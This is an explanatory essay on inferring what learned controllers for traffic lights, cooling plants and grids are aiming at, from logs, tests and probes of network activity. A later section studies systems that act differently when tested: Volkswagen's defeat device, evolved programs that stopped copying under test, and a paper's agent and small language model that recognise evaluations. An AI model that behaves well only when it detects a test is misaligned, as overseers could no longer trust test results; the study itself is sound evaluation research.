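*SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) replaces the network with a short formula that gives each traffic movement through a junction a priority. The controller adds up the priorities of the movements that each phase would release and gives the green light to the phase with the highest total. The formula may use eight measurements, such as the number of cars waiting, and a few arithmetic operations. A computer builds candidate formulas piece by piece, tests them in a simulator, and concentrates on the kinds that give the shortest average travel time.

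For one junction in Hangzhou, the search found

priority = LI × DI²

LI is the number of cars in the incoming lane divided by the combined capacity of the incoming and outgoing lanes. DI is the number of cars in the incoming lane that are close enough to get through during one green light, divided by the total number of cars at the junction.

Liao and colleagues tested SymLight on six simulated road networks based on real cities, and it had the shortest average travel time on all of them. The table compares it on three of these networks with π-Light, whose policy is a short program; MPLight, which uses a neural network; and MaxPressure, a rule designed by hand. Times are in seconds per vehicle.

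| Road network | SymLight | π-Light | MPLight | MaxPressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, first junction | 90 | 92 | 120 | 121 |
| Hangzhou, second junction | 119 | 119 | 123 | 139 |
| Los Angeles, four junctions | 410 | 446 | 578 | 588 |

The formulas also transferred better to another city. When the researchers moved policies from the second Hangzhou junction to Los Angeles without retraining, SymLight averaged 462 seconds, while MPLight averaged 865 and did much worse than the hand-designed rule. The formulas are small enough to run on the cheap microcontrollers that hobbyists use.

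The Hangzhou formula states the whole rule but does not include travel time. Travel time was the aim of the search that produced the formula, and an observer who had only the formula would have to infer that aim. But the formula makes it easy to test candidate goals on paper. If all the lanes have the same capacity and all the cars are near the junction, each movement's priority is proportional to the cube of its queue length. With one movement per phase, the controller always releases the longer queue, as the all-cars goal predicts. Suppose instead that one phase would release a single queue of 6 cars and another would release two queues of 4. The phases' total priorities are in the ratio 6³ to 4³ + 4³, or 216 to 128, so the controller releases 6 cars, whereas the all-cars goal predicts that it would release 8. An observer watching the lights might wait a long time to see such a case.

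The formula also creates a risk because none of the eight measurements records how long anyone has waited. One car on a side street has a priority 8,000 times lower than a queue of 20 on the main road, however long it waits. Unless engineers add a limit, a steady stream of traffic on the main road could hold the car indefinitely. Nobody chose that outcome, and it would barely change the average travel time.

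Such waits occur in simulation. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) studies robot vehicles that regulate junctions by deciding when to stop and go. Under an earlier method with no fairness term in its reward, the longest waits on some approaches were between 270 and 437 seconds. Penalising uneven queues cut the longest waits by up to 63% without making traffic less efficient overall. A log of the earlier system would look much as if it meant to hold up certain streets, although its reward had only omitted fairness.

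### Signals on real streets

Few cities offer a chance to study a learned controller in use. Liao and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that fewer than 5% of North American junctions with signals use adaptive control of any kind. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that a learned controller, also tested in simulation, cut average delays by 11–32% compared with well-tuned vehicle-actuated signals. It warns that many studies simplify the signal timings and that researchers have not done enough to test how trained controllers cope when demand changes.

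The most widespread AI in this field, Google's Green Light, advises engineers and does not operate the lights. Google Research says the project, launched in 2023, is available in over 100 cities, though Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* counts only about 20 taking part. Green Light recommends changes to signal timings, and the City of Boston says its own traffic centre adjusts the lights there.

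Like someone observing an AI that can't speak, Green Light has to infer how traffic signals work from their effects before it can make recommendations. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* explains that it works out when the lights change from where cars repeatedly slow down and stop. Vancouver, which joined in 2026, won't give Google its timing plans, so Green Light has to rely on driving data there. From that data alone, it can recover the rule a signal follows, that is, the length of its cycle and how the green time is shared. But if the main road gets more green time than its traffic needs, the data can't show whether engineers wanted to favour a bus route or just never updated the plan.

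Beijing has gone further and lets AI adjust the lights directly. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that a system at 19 junctions analyses traffic flow and queues, generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, and extends a green light by up to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. Across 13 of the junctions, traffic speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. These may well be real improvements, but Pan and colleagues' larger networks also raised speed by leaving cars on the ramp, so the figures can't show whether drivers on every street benefited. The city would have to publish waiting times for each approach to each junction, including the longest, to show that.

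## What can operators learn from AI that runs cooling plants, power grids and water systems?

The owners of an industrial plant usually know its physics, write down its limits and meter its energy, so a controller's goal ought to be easier to infer there than on a street. Google and DeepMind have published one of the fullest accounts of a learned controller in working plants. In 2016 they built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres, who decided whether to use them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced a new version that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and selects the one that should use the least energy within its safety limits. A local control system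 checks the choice again before carrying it out.

Cooling was about 12% more efficient than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% more efficient nine months later. The operators had also learned from the system's recommendations to spread the cooling load over more machines. Once the system was in direct control, it surprised them in winter by making the water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

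### Scoring a hundred thousand options

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related system, BCOOLER, which they tested with the building-management company Trane. It ran the cooling for several buildings on a university campus and for a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In such places, chilled water carries heat from the rooms to a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator and passes the heat to a second loop of water. Outdoor cooling towers then release the heat into the air. Engineers normally program a set of rules, called the Sequence of Operations, to control which machines run and the target for each, such as a water temperature. These targets are called setpoints.

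BCOOLER receives 50 measurements every five minutes and chooses 12 actions, mostly setpoints and how many machines to run. Its reward is the negative of the energy used. It must also stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the sensor readings that follow.

Ten neural networks, each started from different random numbers, predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value that each reading with a limit will reach. The more their predictions differ, the greater the uncertainty. BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 permitted actions and discards any that might break a limit, allowing for this uncertainty. It then adds the uncertainty to each remaining action's predicted power use and usually takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water must not exceed 45°F (about 7°C) and that three options remain.

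| Option | Predicted power, kW | Predicted warmest water, °F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 | 44.8 ± 0.3 | discarded, because it might reach 45.1 |
| B | 410 ± 30 | 44.5 ± 0.3 | allowed, scores 440 |
| C | 425 ± 5 | 44.0 ± 0.2 | allowed, scores 430 and wins |

BCOOLER chose C because A was too close to the limit and the prediction for B was uncertain. An engineer who knew only the three power predictions and the final choice might wrongly conclude that BCOOLER prefers cold water. In one decision out of 20, BCOOLER explores. It then subtracts the uncertainty, which gives B a score of 380 and C 420, and picks at random with better odds for lower scores. An odd setting in the log may therefore be a trial, and is weak evidence of what the system prefers the rest of the time.

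An engineer with access to these scores can read BCOOLER's goal far more directly than the junction controller's. Unlike the junction controller's frozen network, BCOOLER scores the predicted results of its options before every choice, so its behaviour would change as soon as someone changed the scoring. The design also rules out some intentions. BCOOLER predicts only a quarter of an hour ahead, so if it chilled a building at dawn before a hot day, it could not be preparing for the afternoon, though an observer might think it was.

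### Did it save energy?

Luo and colleagues let BCOOLER and the rulebook run each plant on alternate days for three months. They left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and about 13% less in the mixed-use complex. This is a fairer test than Google's, which compared the AI with past performance. Trane had tuned the rulebook beforehand, so an ordinary plant might have saved more.

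The savings were largest in cool weather and under light loads, probably because operators have few options when machines are near full capacity. The savings also grew during the test. Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and autumn weather as reasons, but cannot separate their effects.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) still classes this evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning until a public primary source shows that it is more than predictive control. In predictive control, a model forecasts the effects of each setting and an optimiser picks the best. For inferring the system's goal, the label matters less than the fact that the system compares predicted outcomes.

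### Choices that looked wrong

BCOOLER often cooled the water in the second loop further than the rulebook did. This makes the cooling towers work harder, so an operator who watched only the towers' electricity meter would think the system was wasting power. But the chillers need less power when they can pass their heat to colder water, and total power use fell. To check this, Luo and colleagues compared moments with similar weather, load, supply temperature and numbers of chillers running, and found that total power was lower at colder settings. This is only a correlation, but it matches what physics predicts. Few observers of street traffic have such a theory to check their findings against.

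BCOOLER also seemed to break a rule because two sensors disagreed. The water supplied to the building was not supposed to exceed 45°F, yet BCOOLER sometimes set a chiller to produce water at 47°F. The limit applied to a master sensor in the shared pipe, and the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher, so a setting of 47°F gave 45°F at the master sensor. BCOOLER had learned this from the data. Luo and colleagues count the higher setting as an improvement because warmer water takes less energy to produce.

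Whether BCOOLER kept the water within the limit depends on which sensor was wrong. If the chiller's sensor read too high, the building got water at 45°F, and BCOOLER respected the limit. If the master sensor read too low, the water was really at 47°F, and BCOOLER kept only the reading within bounds. It would have chosen the same setpoint either way, because its limit refers to the reading. Similarly, the system at the junction could bring down the detector's count without releasing cars. Operators could use a calibrated thermometer in the pipe to measure the temperature of the water the building received, but BCOOLER's limit would still apply to the sensor reading.

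### When something else changes the action

The actions that reach a plant's machines may not be the ones its AI preferred. The building's management system can alter BCOOLER's commands before passing them on. A hand-written rule sets how many chillers run, because a chiller must not switch on or off more than once in two hours and the networks predict only 15 minutes ahead. The number of chillers running therefore mostly reflects the engineers' rule, not BCOOLER's goal. On cold days, when the plant can cool water without running the chillers' compressors, BCOOLER still outputs settings for both modes, and the plant ignores those that don't apply, so some commands in the log have no effect.

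An AI system's limits can also hide its preferences. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the rulebook's, and several times found that the rulebook took an action BCOOLER would also have taken if its limits had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. At other times the limits conflicted and left BCOOLER no permitted action, so the rulebook took over again.

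An observer who mistakes a safety layer's choices for the controller's can become very confident in the wrong goal. Suppose a power grid controller can relieve an overloaded line either by rerouting current through a substation or by cutting off the east of the city. A controller that aims to keep everyone supplied would reroute 95% of the time, while one that gives no weight to supplying the east would pick each option half the time. The line overloads five times, and the east loses power every time. An observer who attributes all five cuts to the controller would multiply together five factors of 0.5/0.05, or 10, and get odds of 100,000 to 1 that it gives no weight to supplying the east.

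But if repair crews were at the substation all month, and a safety rule blocked rerouting while they were there, the east would have lost power under either goal, so the five blackouts are not evidence for either one. If the log also shows that the controller proposed rerouting each time, the evidence favors the other goal by (0.95/0.5)⁵, or about 25 to 1.

Human operators also affect what the record shows. With Google's 2016 system, they decided which recommendations to carry out, so the settings the plant used reflected their judgement as well as the AI's. With BCOOLER, both the developers and Trane could switch off AI control if they disliked its recommendations. That is a sensible precaution, but it cuts short the episodes an investigator would most like to study, so the remaining record makes the controller's behaviour look more acceptable than it may be.

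Changes over time also make the controller's behaviour harder to interpret. Dirt and mineral deposits build up in a chiller over months, and cleaning makes it suddenly more efficient. Temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. Energy use can therefore rise because of the equipment while the controller's behaviour stays the same. The controller can also change while the equipment stays the same, because BCOOLER retrains every day. The methods that multiply probabilities over a long log assume a single fixed policy, but three months of BCOOLER's decisions come from dozens of slightly different ones.

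### A model that ignored its own controls

BCOOLER's early networks often ignored the actions completely when predicting energy use, a fault that their accuracy alone would not have revealed. They had learned largely from records of the rulebook running the plant. The rulebook always responds to the same conditions in the same way, and many of its settings never changed, so the networks could predict energy use well from the sensor readings alone.

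A controller with such a model may have the right goal and still choose badly, because it predicts that every setting will cost the same. To an observer, its settings could look arbitrary or seem to serve some other purpose.

Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one action at a time in a recorded situation and comparing the change in the network's prediction with the change they expected. For example, historical data showed that when a building needs about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW), two chillers use more energy than one, but at 800 tons they use less. A network that gave the same prediction for one chiller and for two failed the test. The researchers wrote a few dozen such expectations, based on expert knowledge and past data, and used the combined result as their main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. The expectations needed support from the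 data because a network could also score lower if it had learned something the engineers didn't know.

To fix the fault, the researchers cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own parts of the network. Even then, the model did not learn how the number of pumps in the second water loop affected energy use. They tried training only on data collected while BCOOLER was in control, although they had about ten times as much from when the rulebook was in control. BCOOLER's data included exploratory actions, which broke up combinations of settings that had always occurred together, much as a deliberate experiment would. Some of the changes to the inputs increased the ordinary prediction error but improved the test results. An operator who asks a vendor how accurate its model is should therefore also ask how the predictions change when someone changes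 a setting.

### Masking a sensor or holding back a pump

Testing a model's predictions shows what it has learned about the plant. If a policy makes no explicit predictions, an engineer has to interfere with the sensors or machinery and watch how the policy responds. Jagtap (2026), in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, sets out how this could work for air moving at close to the speed of sound or faster. At some speeds, the shock wave on an aircraft's wing moves back and forth and shakes the structure. A learned controller might read a few pressure sensors and fire small jets of air to steady the shock wave. If the shaking stops, the controller may be tracking the shock wave or another signal that usually moves with it.

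Jagtap proposes silencing the sensor nearest the shock, shifting the jets' timing relative to the shock's movement, and slightly changing the wing's speed or angle. Engineers can check an explanation of the policy in the same way. If the explanation is right, control should get worse when they remove a sensor listed as important, but not when they remove one listed as irrelevant. They can also compare the policy with a hand-designed controller whose workings they know. If the learned policy follows the same logic, that is evidence that it relies on the physics. If it doesn't, Jagtap writes, the departure is "either a discovery or a warning". The article is a perspective on the field and reports no results from these tests.

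These experiments are harder than feeding invented queues to a junction controller on a desk, because the policy changes the flow it then senses. Suppose a pump fills a town's water tank every night from one o'clock until five, when the tank is full. The controller may be following the water level or the clock. To find out, an engineer keeps the pump off until half past one, whatever the controller commands. If the controller follows the level, it will keep pumping until half past five. If it follows the clock, it will stop at five, leaving the tank short by an eighth of the night's water.

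Masking the level sensor would be a riskier way to find out. If the engineer froze the reading at half full, a controller that follows the level would keep pumping until the tank overflowed. Such a test needs a simulator or an independent cut-off.

Simulators can introduce errors of their own, a problem Jagtap considers especially serious for fast flows. The software may blur a shock wave or make it wobble, and a controller trained in the simulator can learn to steady that numerical error. Masking sensors in the same simulator would then correctly show that the controller responds to the simulated shock, but not that it is steadying an error. Jagtap therefore recommends repeating the tests in a more accurate simulation and eventually in a physical experiment. BCOOLER avoided this problem by learning in the real plant, but it got only about 300 data points a day.

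### What operators have to record

An operator can tell what a controller proposed from what a safety layer changed it to only if someone stored both. The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology controls physical processes, such as dams, wastewater treatment and traffic. According to CISA, language models are mostly used in the business layers of organisations that run such technology, while other kinds of predictive model are typical closer to the machinery. Much of the AI closest to the machinery therefore cannot explain its actions in words.

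The guidance, which is not binding, advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and of any components that rely on them. These include any safety layer that checks an AI's commands, so operators would have a record of both the command and what the layer did with it. Operators should also log the AI under an identity distinct from people and ordinary machines. After a failure like those of November 2026, such a log would help an investigator establish whether an AI had issued the command. CISA and its partners also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They encourage operators to explore tools that explain AI decisions, but call it "an open question" whether these techniques are adequate for industrial plants.

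The European Union's AI Act does impose duties, though perhaps on fewer systems than people expect. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system operates. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and it does not explicitly require a plant controller's log to show rejected options or commands that a safety layer changed. *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which could be too short to reveal the slow fouling of a chiller.

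These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system into service before the relevant date, further units of the same model are also exempt from the new requirements as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

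Many plant controllers may never come under the rules for high-risk AI. RTR, the Austrian regulator, explains that AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an example of such a component, an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* on the Commission's draft guidelines, describes the test as a "narrow gateway".

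The Omnibus clarified that a system used only for purposes such as improving performance or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that cuts off districts to prevent a wider blackout would probably count as a safety component, but one that lowers a data centre's cooling bill might not. Cooling controllers, the kind engineers have documented best, could therefore be exempt from the duty to keep logs.

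The Act also would not help a member of the public find out what such a system was doing. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it excludes critical infrastructure. If the shopkeeper lived in the EU, she could not use it to make the council explain her traffic lights, whether or not they counted as a safety component.

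## What if the system behaves differently when it is being tested?

The mazes and invented queue counts described earlier are useful only if an agent acts the same way in a test as it would in the same situation during normal use. If it acts differently when tested, the results may not show what goal it pursues the rest of the time.

Suppose a junction controller receives the two queue counts and a signal from a pedestrian button, and remembers whether anyone has pressed the button since midnight. It gives the green light to the longer queue until the first press, and always favours the main road after that. An engineer who tests a copy at a desk with all 121 pairs of queues, but never sends a button signal, will conclude that it has the all-cars goal. On the street, once someone presses the button in the morning, the main-road goal will predict the lights for the rest of the day. This could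 happen without anyone planning it, for example if the contractor trained the controller partly in a simulator without pedestrians and partly in one that had pedestrians but an empty side street.

### A car that passed in the laboratory

The clearest physical example is the engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. It was not AI, since it followed handwritten rules and learned nothing, and the intention behind it belonged to the people who wrote it. But for years outsiders had only the exhaust to judge it by, much like someone observing a silent machine.

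Regulators test new cars on a dynamometer, which holds the car still while its wheels turn through a published schedule of speeds. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads in California with portable instruments. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) paid for the work. It wanted to show European legislators that low emissions of nitrogen oxides were feasible, according to a timeline from the university's emissions centre (CAFEE, 2019).

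*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars with high emissions as Volkswagens. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

| Car | In the laboratory | On five road routes |
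|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen that injects urea into the exhaust | 0.016 g/km, about 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |

The third car kept to the limit on the road except on a hilly rural route, where it exceeded it about tenfold.

Thompson and colleagues did not say what caused the gap, but their data weaken several innocent explanations. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions, while the engines on the road were already warm. None of the cars indicated a fault. One of the Volkswagens emitted more while it was burning soot out of its filter, but this at most doubled the result. Hills clearly mattered, and the other Volkswagen met the limit when it cruised at about 120 km/h on flat ground, so it did not exceed the limit everywhere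 outside the laboratory. The measurements gave regulators a strong reason to ask questions, but could not show that anything in the car had recognised the test.

California's regulator, working with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), questioned Volkswagen for over a year and ran further tests. Volkswagen's staff offered fixes and false explanations until September 2015, when its engineers admitted what the software did. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, with emissions up to 40 times the standard in normal driving.

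### What the code showed

The fullest public account of the software, *How They Did It*, came after the admission and a year-long investigation (UC San Diego, 2017). Contag, Li and colleagues worked from the engine control unit's program and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online.

They found a variable, labelled as an "acoustic condition", that was 1 when the software treated the car as under test and 0 in normal driving. When the engine started, the software set it to 1 if the air pressure was high enough and the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140°C, which is nearly always true. The software then compared the distance the car had covered over time with pairs of curves, which marked the most and least distance a car could have covered at each moment of a known test. Once the distance had fallen outside every pair at least once, the variable changed to 0 and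 the engine switched to different settings. Later versions had ten pairs of curves and also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20° from straight ahead for about a second, since a car on a dynamometer doesn't need to be steered.

Hills or a warm engine can cause a gap in emissions, but it is hard to think of an ordinary use for a rule that compares a journey with the schedules of official tests. The code therefore confirmed what the measurements had only suggested. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the control software and found a potential "defeat device", the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406 of them.

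Code does not show why its makers wanted it. The best source for their reasons is the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. Supervisors realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the new American emissions limit and also attracted enough customers, so employees working under them designed software to recognise the test instead. When some engineers objected in 2006, a supervisor told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught. In the cars with larger engines, cleaning the exhaust less on the road saved urea, which allowed a smaller tank and left more room in the boot.

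An earlier case shows why the motive needs separate evidence. Contag and colleagues recount that General Motors sold Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. The richer mixture addressed a stalling problem. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so the cars passed, but on the road they exceeded the carbon monoxide limit. Emissions figures alone would have shown the same pattern as Volkswagen's, with low emissions in the test and high emissions on the road.

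### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

A system can come to behave differently during a test without anyone designing it to. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed computer programs by random variation and selection. In one, self-copying programs called digital organisms evolved to stop replicating in the environment where the researcher tested them.

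Selection can produce this result even if no program represents that it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test removes half of the fast-copying programs in each generation, and that one program in 10,000 happens to stop copying under the test's conditions. The test never removes that program or its descendants, so their numbers double relative to the rest in every generation. After 14 generations, they are the majority. Eventually fast copying nearly vanishes during the test but remains as common as ever outside it.

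An anecdote shows that something can happen but doesn't show how often. But if a developer trains many controllers, discards those that fail a fixed test and trains variations of the rest, the developer is also selecting for whatever passes, including behaviour that appears only under the test's conditions.

### What passing a test can prove

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a theorem about whether tests can show that a language model is aligned, meaning roughly that it follows the intended standards in every situation and not just in tests. The theorem assumes that the tests cover only some of the situations the system could meet, that the system can respond to signals correlated with being tested, and that there are two possible systems that act identically in the tests but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, an observer cannot tell which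 of the two systems is present, no matter how many results those tests produce.

The proof is short because its third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Its practical importance depends on whether such pairs of systems exist, and Santos-Grueiro builds one that uses no language. An agent crosses a grid of 100 squares, some of them lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava whether or not the guardrails are there. The other takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Each agent made 100,000 crossings in the tests and another 100,000 in use.

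| | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Relies on guardrails to choose a path | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent failed one fewer test than the safe one. Santos-Grueiro wrote the second agent's rule by hand, so the result shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training tends to produce one. The paper also points out that an agent may depend on the guardrails simply because it never learned to cross without them. Nobody could use the tests to distinguish that agent from one that switches between objectives.

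The theorem doesn't depend on words, so it applies to controllers whenever its assumptions hold. Those assumptions fail for the simplest controllers, such as a frozen junction controller that receives only two counts and has no memory, because an engineer can try every pair of counts at a desk. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests could in principle identify a system this limited. But nobody can try every combination of inputs to a self-driving car or to a cooling plant's controller with thousands of sensors, and an empty track or a freshly calibrated sensor could reveal a test as clearly as a sentence would.

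The paper also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the probability of any set of actions in tests and its probability in use. I is the mutual information between the system's inputs and the setting (test or use), assuming the two settings are equally likely beforehand. It measures how much the inputs reveal about whether the system is being tested. If they reveal nothing, I is zero and the system cannot behave differently in tests.

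Suppose the junction controller has no memory, and someone is pressing the pedestrian button at 2% of its decisions on the street but never in tests. Then I is about 0.007, and the formula limits the difference to 12%. The true limit is only 2%, because the controller can act differently only while someone is pressing. But if the controller remembers the button, its inputs in effect include everything since midnight, and one press can change every later decision that day. Small clues that look harmless at a single moment can therefore add up. Volkswagen's software also had a memory. Once the journey no longer matched any known test, the car stayed in road mode until the driver next started the engine.

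### Changing the test, or leaving it

The most direct solution is to measure the system in ordinary use. An observer who watched the guardrail agent make only ten crossings in use would have a 99.9% chance of seeing it fail at least once, whereas 100,000 crossings in the tests revealed nothing unusual. ICCT (2014) extended the road measurements to 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, covering 6,400 kilometres. However, failures in use harm real people, so this method suits exhaust fumes better than collisions. Conditions on the road also vary, so a manufacturer can blame them for bad results.

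Testers can also vary the cues a system might use to recognise a test. On 25 September 2015, a week after its first formal notice to Volkswagen, the EPA said it would add checks designed to find defeat devices. According to an EPA statement reprinted by ScienceBlog, the new tests led directly to a second notice on 2 November, about cars with 3.0-litre engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. DieselNet reports that the software in those cars used a timer to end the cleaner mode exactly one second after the initial phases of the test. A tester can expose such a timer by driving longer than the schedule requires.

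Changing one cue at a time shows which one matters, but it can miss software that checks several. Volkswagen's cars stayed in test mode as long as the journey matched any one of the stored tests, so a tester who turned the steering wheel while following the official speeds exactly might have seen no change. Driving on a real road changed every cue at once, which showed that the cars behaved differently outside the test but not why. A sensible order is to change every cue first and then, if the behaviour changes, restore them one by one.

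A new cue easily disrupts the behavior of some systems. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced normal use. The model was always right with the original wording, but with reworded instructions it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and usually gave neither label. Volkswagen's software depended less on an exact cue, since one of its pairs of curves fitted ten different official tests.

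Comparing logs from tests and from use can reveal a cue that nobody thought to vary. Suppose that with queues of 4 and 9, the controller with the pedestrian button gives the side street the green light in all 100 test decisions but in only 55 of 100 decisions in use. An engineer can sort the decisions made in use by everything else in the log. If the side street got the green light in all 50 decisions before the day's first button press and in only 5 of the 50 after it, the button is probably the cue, and a desk test with a simulated press can confirm it. The situations compared have to match closely, as with the warm and cold engines, and the comparison can't reveal a cue that the log omits.

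Physical wear can serve as a crude record of how a machine has been running. In 2012, parts began to fail in Volkswagens on American roads. The company's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode during ordinary driving, which strained the exhaust system. They then added the check on the steering wheel so that the software would recognise tests more accurately. An outsider who had compared the failed parts with the makers' own endurance tests might have learned that something was switching the engine between two modes.

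A goal-seeking system can also be designed to obscure its goal, so even matching records from tests and use do not rule out a hidden one. Santos-Grueiro concludes that observers need evidence from inside the system, but does not claim that present tools are good enough. Contag and colleagues could read a rule that people had written, whose curves matched published schedules. A trained network contains no such rule in readable form, so anyone looking for a test detector in one must first work out what its internal activity represents.

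## What can be read inside a network that has no language?

A trained network turns each input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called its activity. Some networks keep part of this activity from one step to the next as a memory. Researchers have found plans and expectations in the activity of networks that produce no language. They have also found plans that a network does not follow, and purposeful behaviour without a corresponding plan.

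### Training a probe

Take the controller that serves the longer queue until someone presses the pedestrian button, then favours the main road for the rest of the day. Suppose it is a network, and an engineer suspects that its memory holds a trace of the button. The engineer records the memory at 1,000 moments and uses the log to label each one "pressed" or "not pressed yet". A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the label from the recorded numbers. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number m by a weight w, adds the results and an offset b, and turns the total into a probability:

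score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + b

probability of "pressed" = 1/(1 + exp(−score))

Training the probe adjusts its weights and offset until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The controller doesn't change. If the controller's memory had just two numbers, and training gave weights of 4 and −1 and an offset of −2, a memory of 0.9 and 0.2 would score 3.6 − 0.2 − 2 = 1.4, which converts to a probability of about 80%. The engineer then tests the probe on moments it was not trained on.

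A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. If the controller also receives the time of day, the probe may learn only that somebody has nearly always pressed the button by noon. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the raw input and check that the first one does better. They also keep probes simple, because a large one could compute the answer instead of reading it from the network.

Even a real trace of the button press may have no effect on the lights. The network might store the press only to run the pedestrian signal, and the probe would still detect it. The engineer has to change the trace to find out whether the lights depend on it. When the queues are 4 and 9 and nobody has pressed the button yet, the engineer can add the probe's weights to the memory, which raises the "pressed" score, and see whether the green light moves from the side street to the main road. Other methods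 set part of the activity to zero (ablation) or copy it from a run with a different input (patching). Since any large change might disturb the lights, the engineer should also try random changes of the same size for comparison.

### A plan for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers had given it no model of what its moves lead to and no planning procedure. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares.

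The researchers guessed that a plan would specify, for every square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and from which side the agent would next step onto it. They ran the agent for 3,000 episodes, labelled each square with what happened there later in the episode, and trained probes to predict these labels from the 32 numbers for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, although nothing on the board had changed.

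To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
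|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly from one set to another, so the result for boxes in the first layer is not very convincing. The results in the third layer are convincing. The plan exists before the agent acts on it, it concerns what will happen on the board, and changing it changes what the agent does. This makes the plan a good candidate for an intention, if intention is an inner state.

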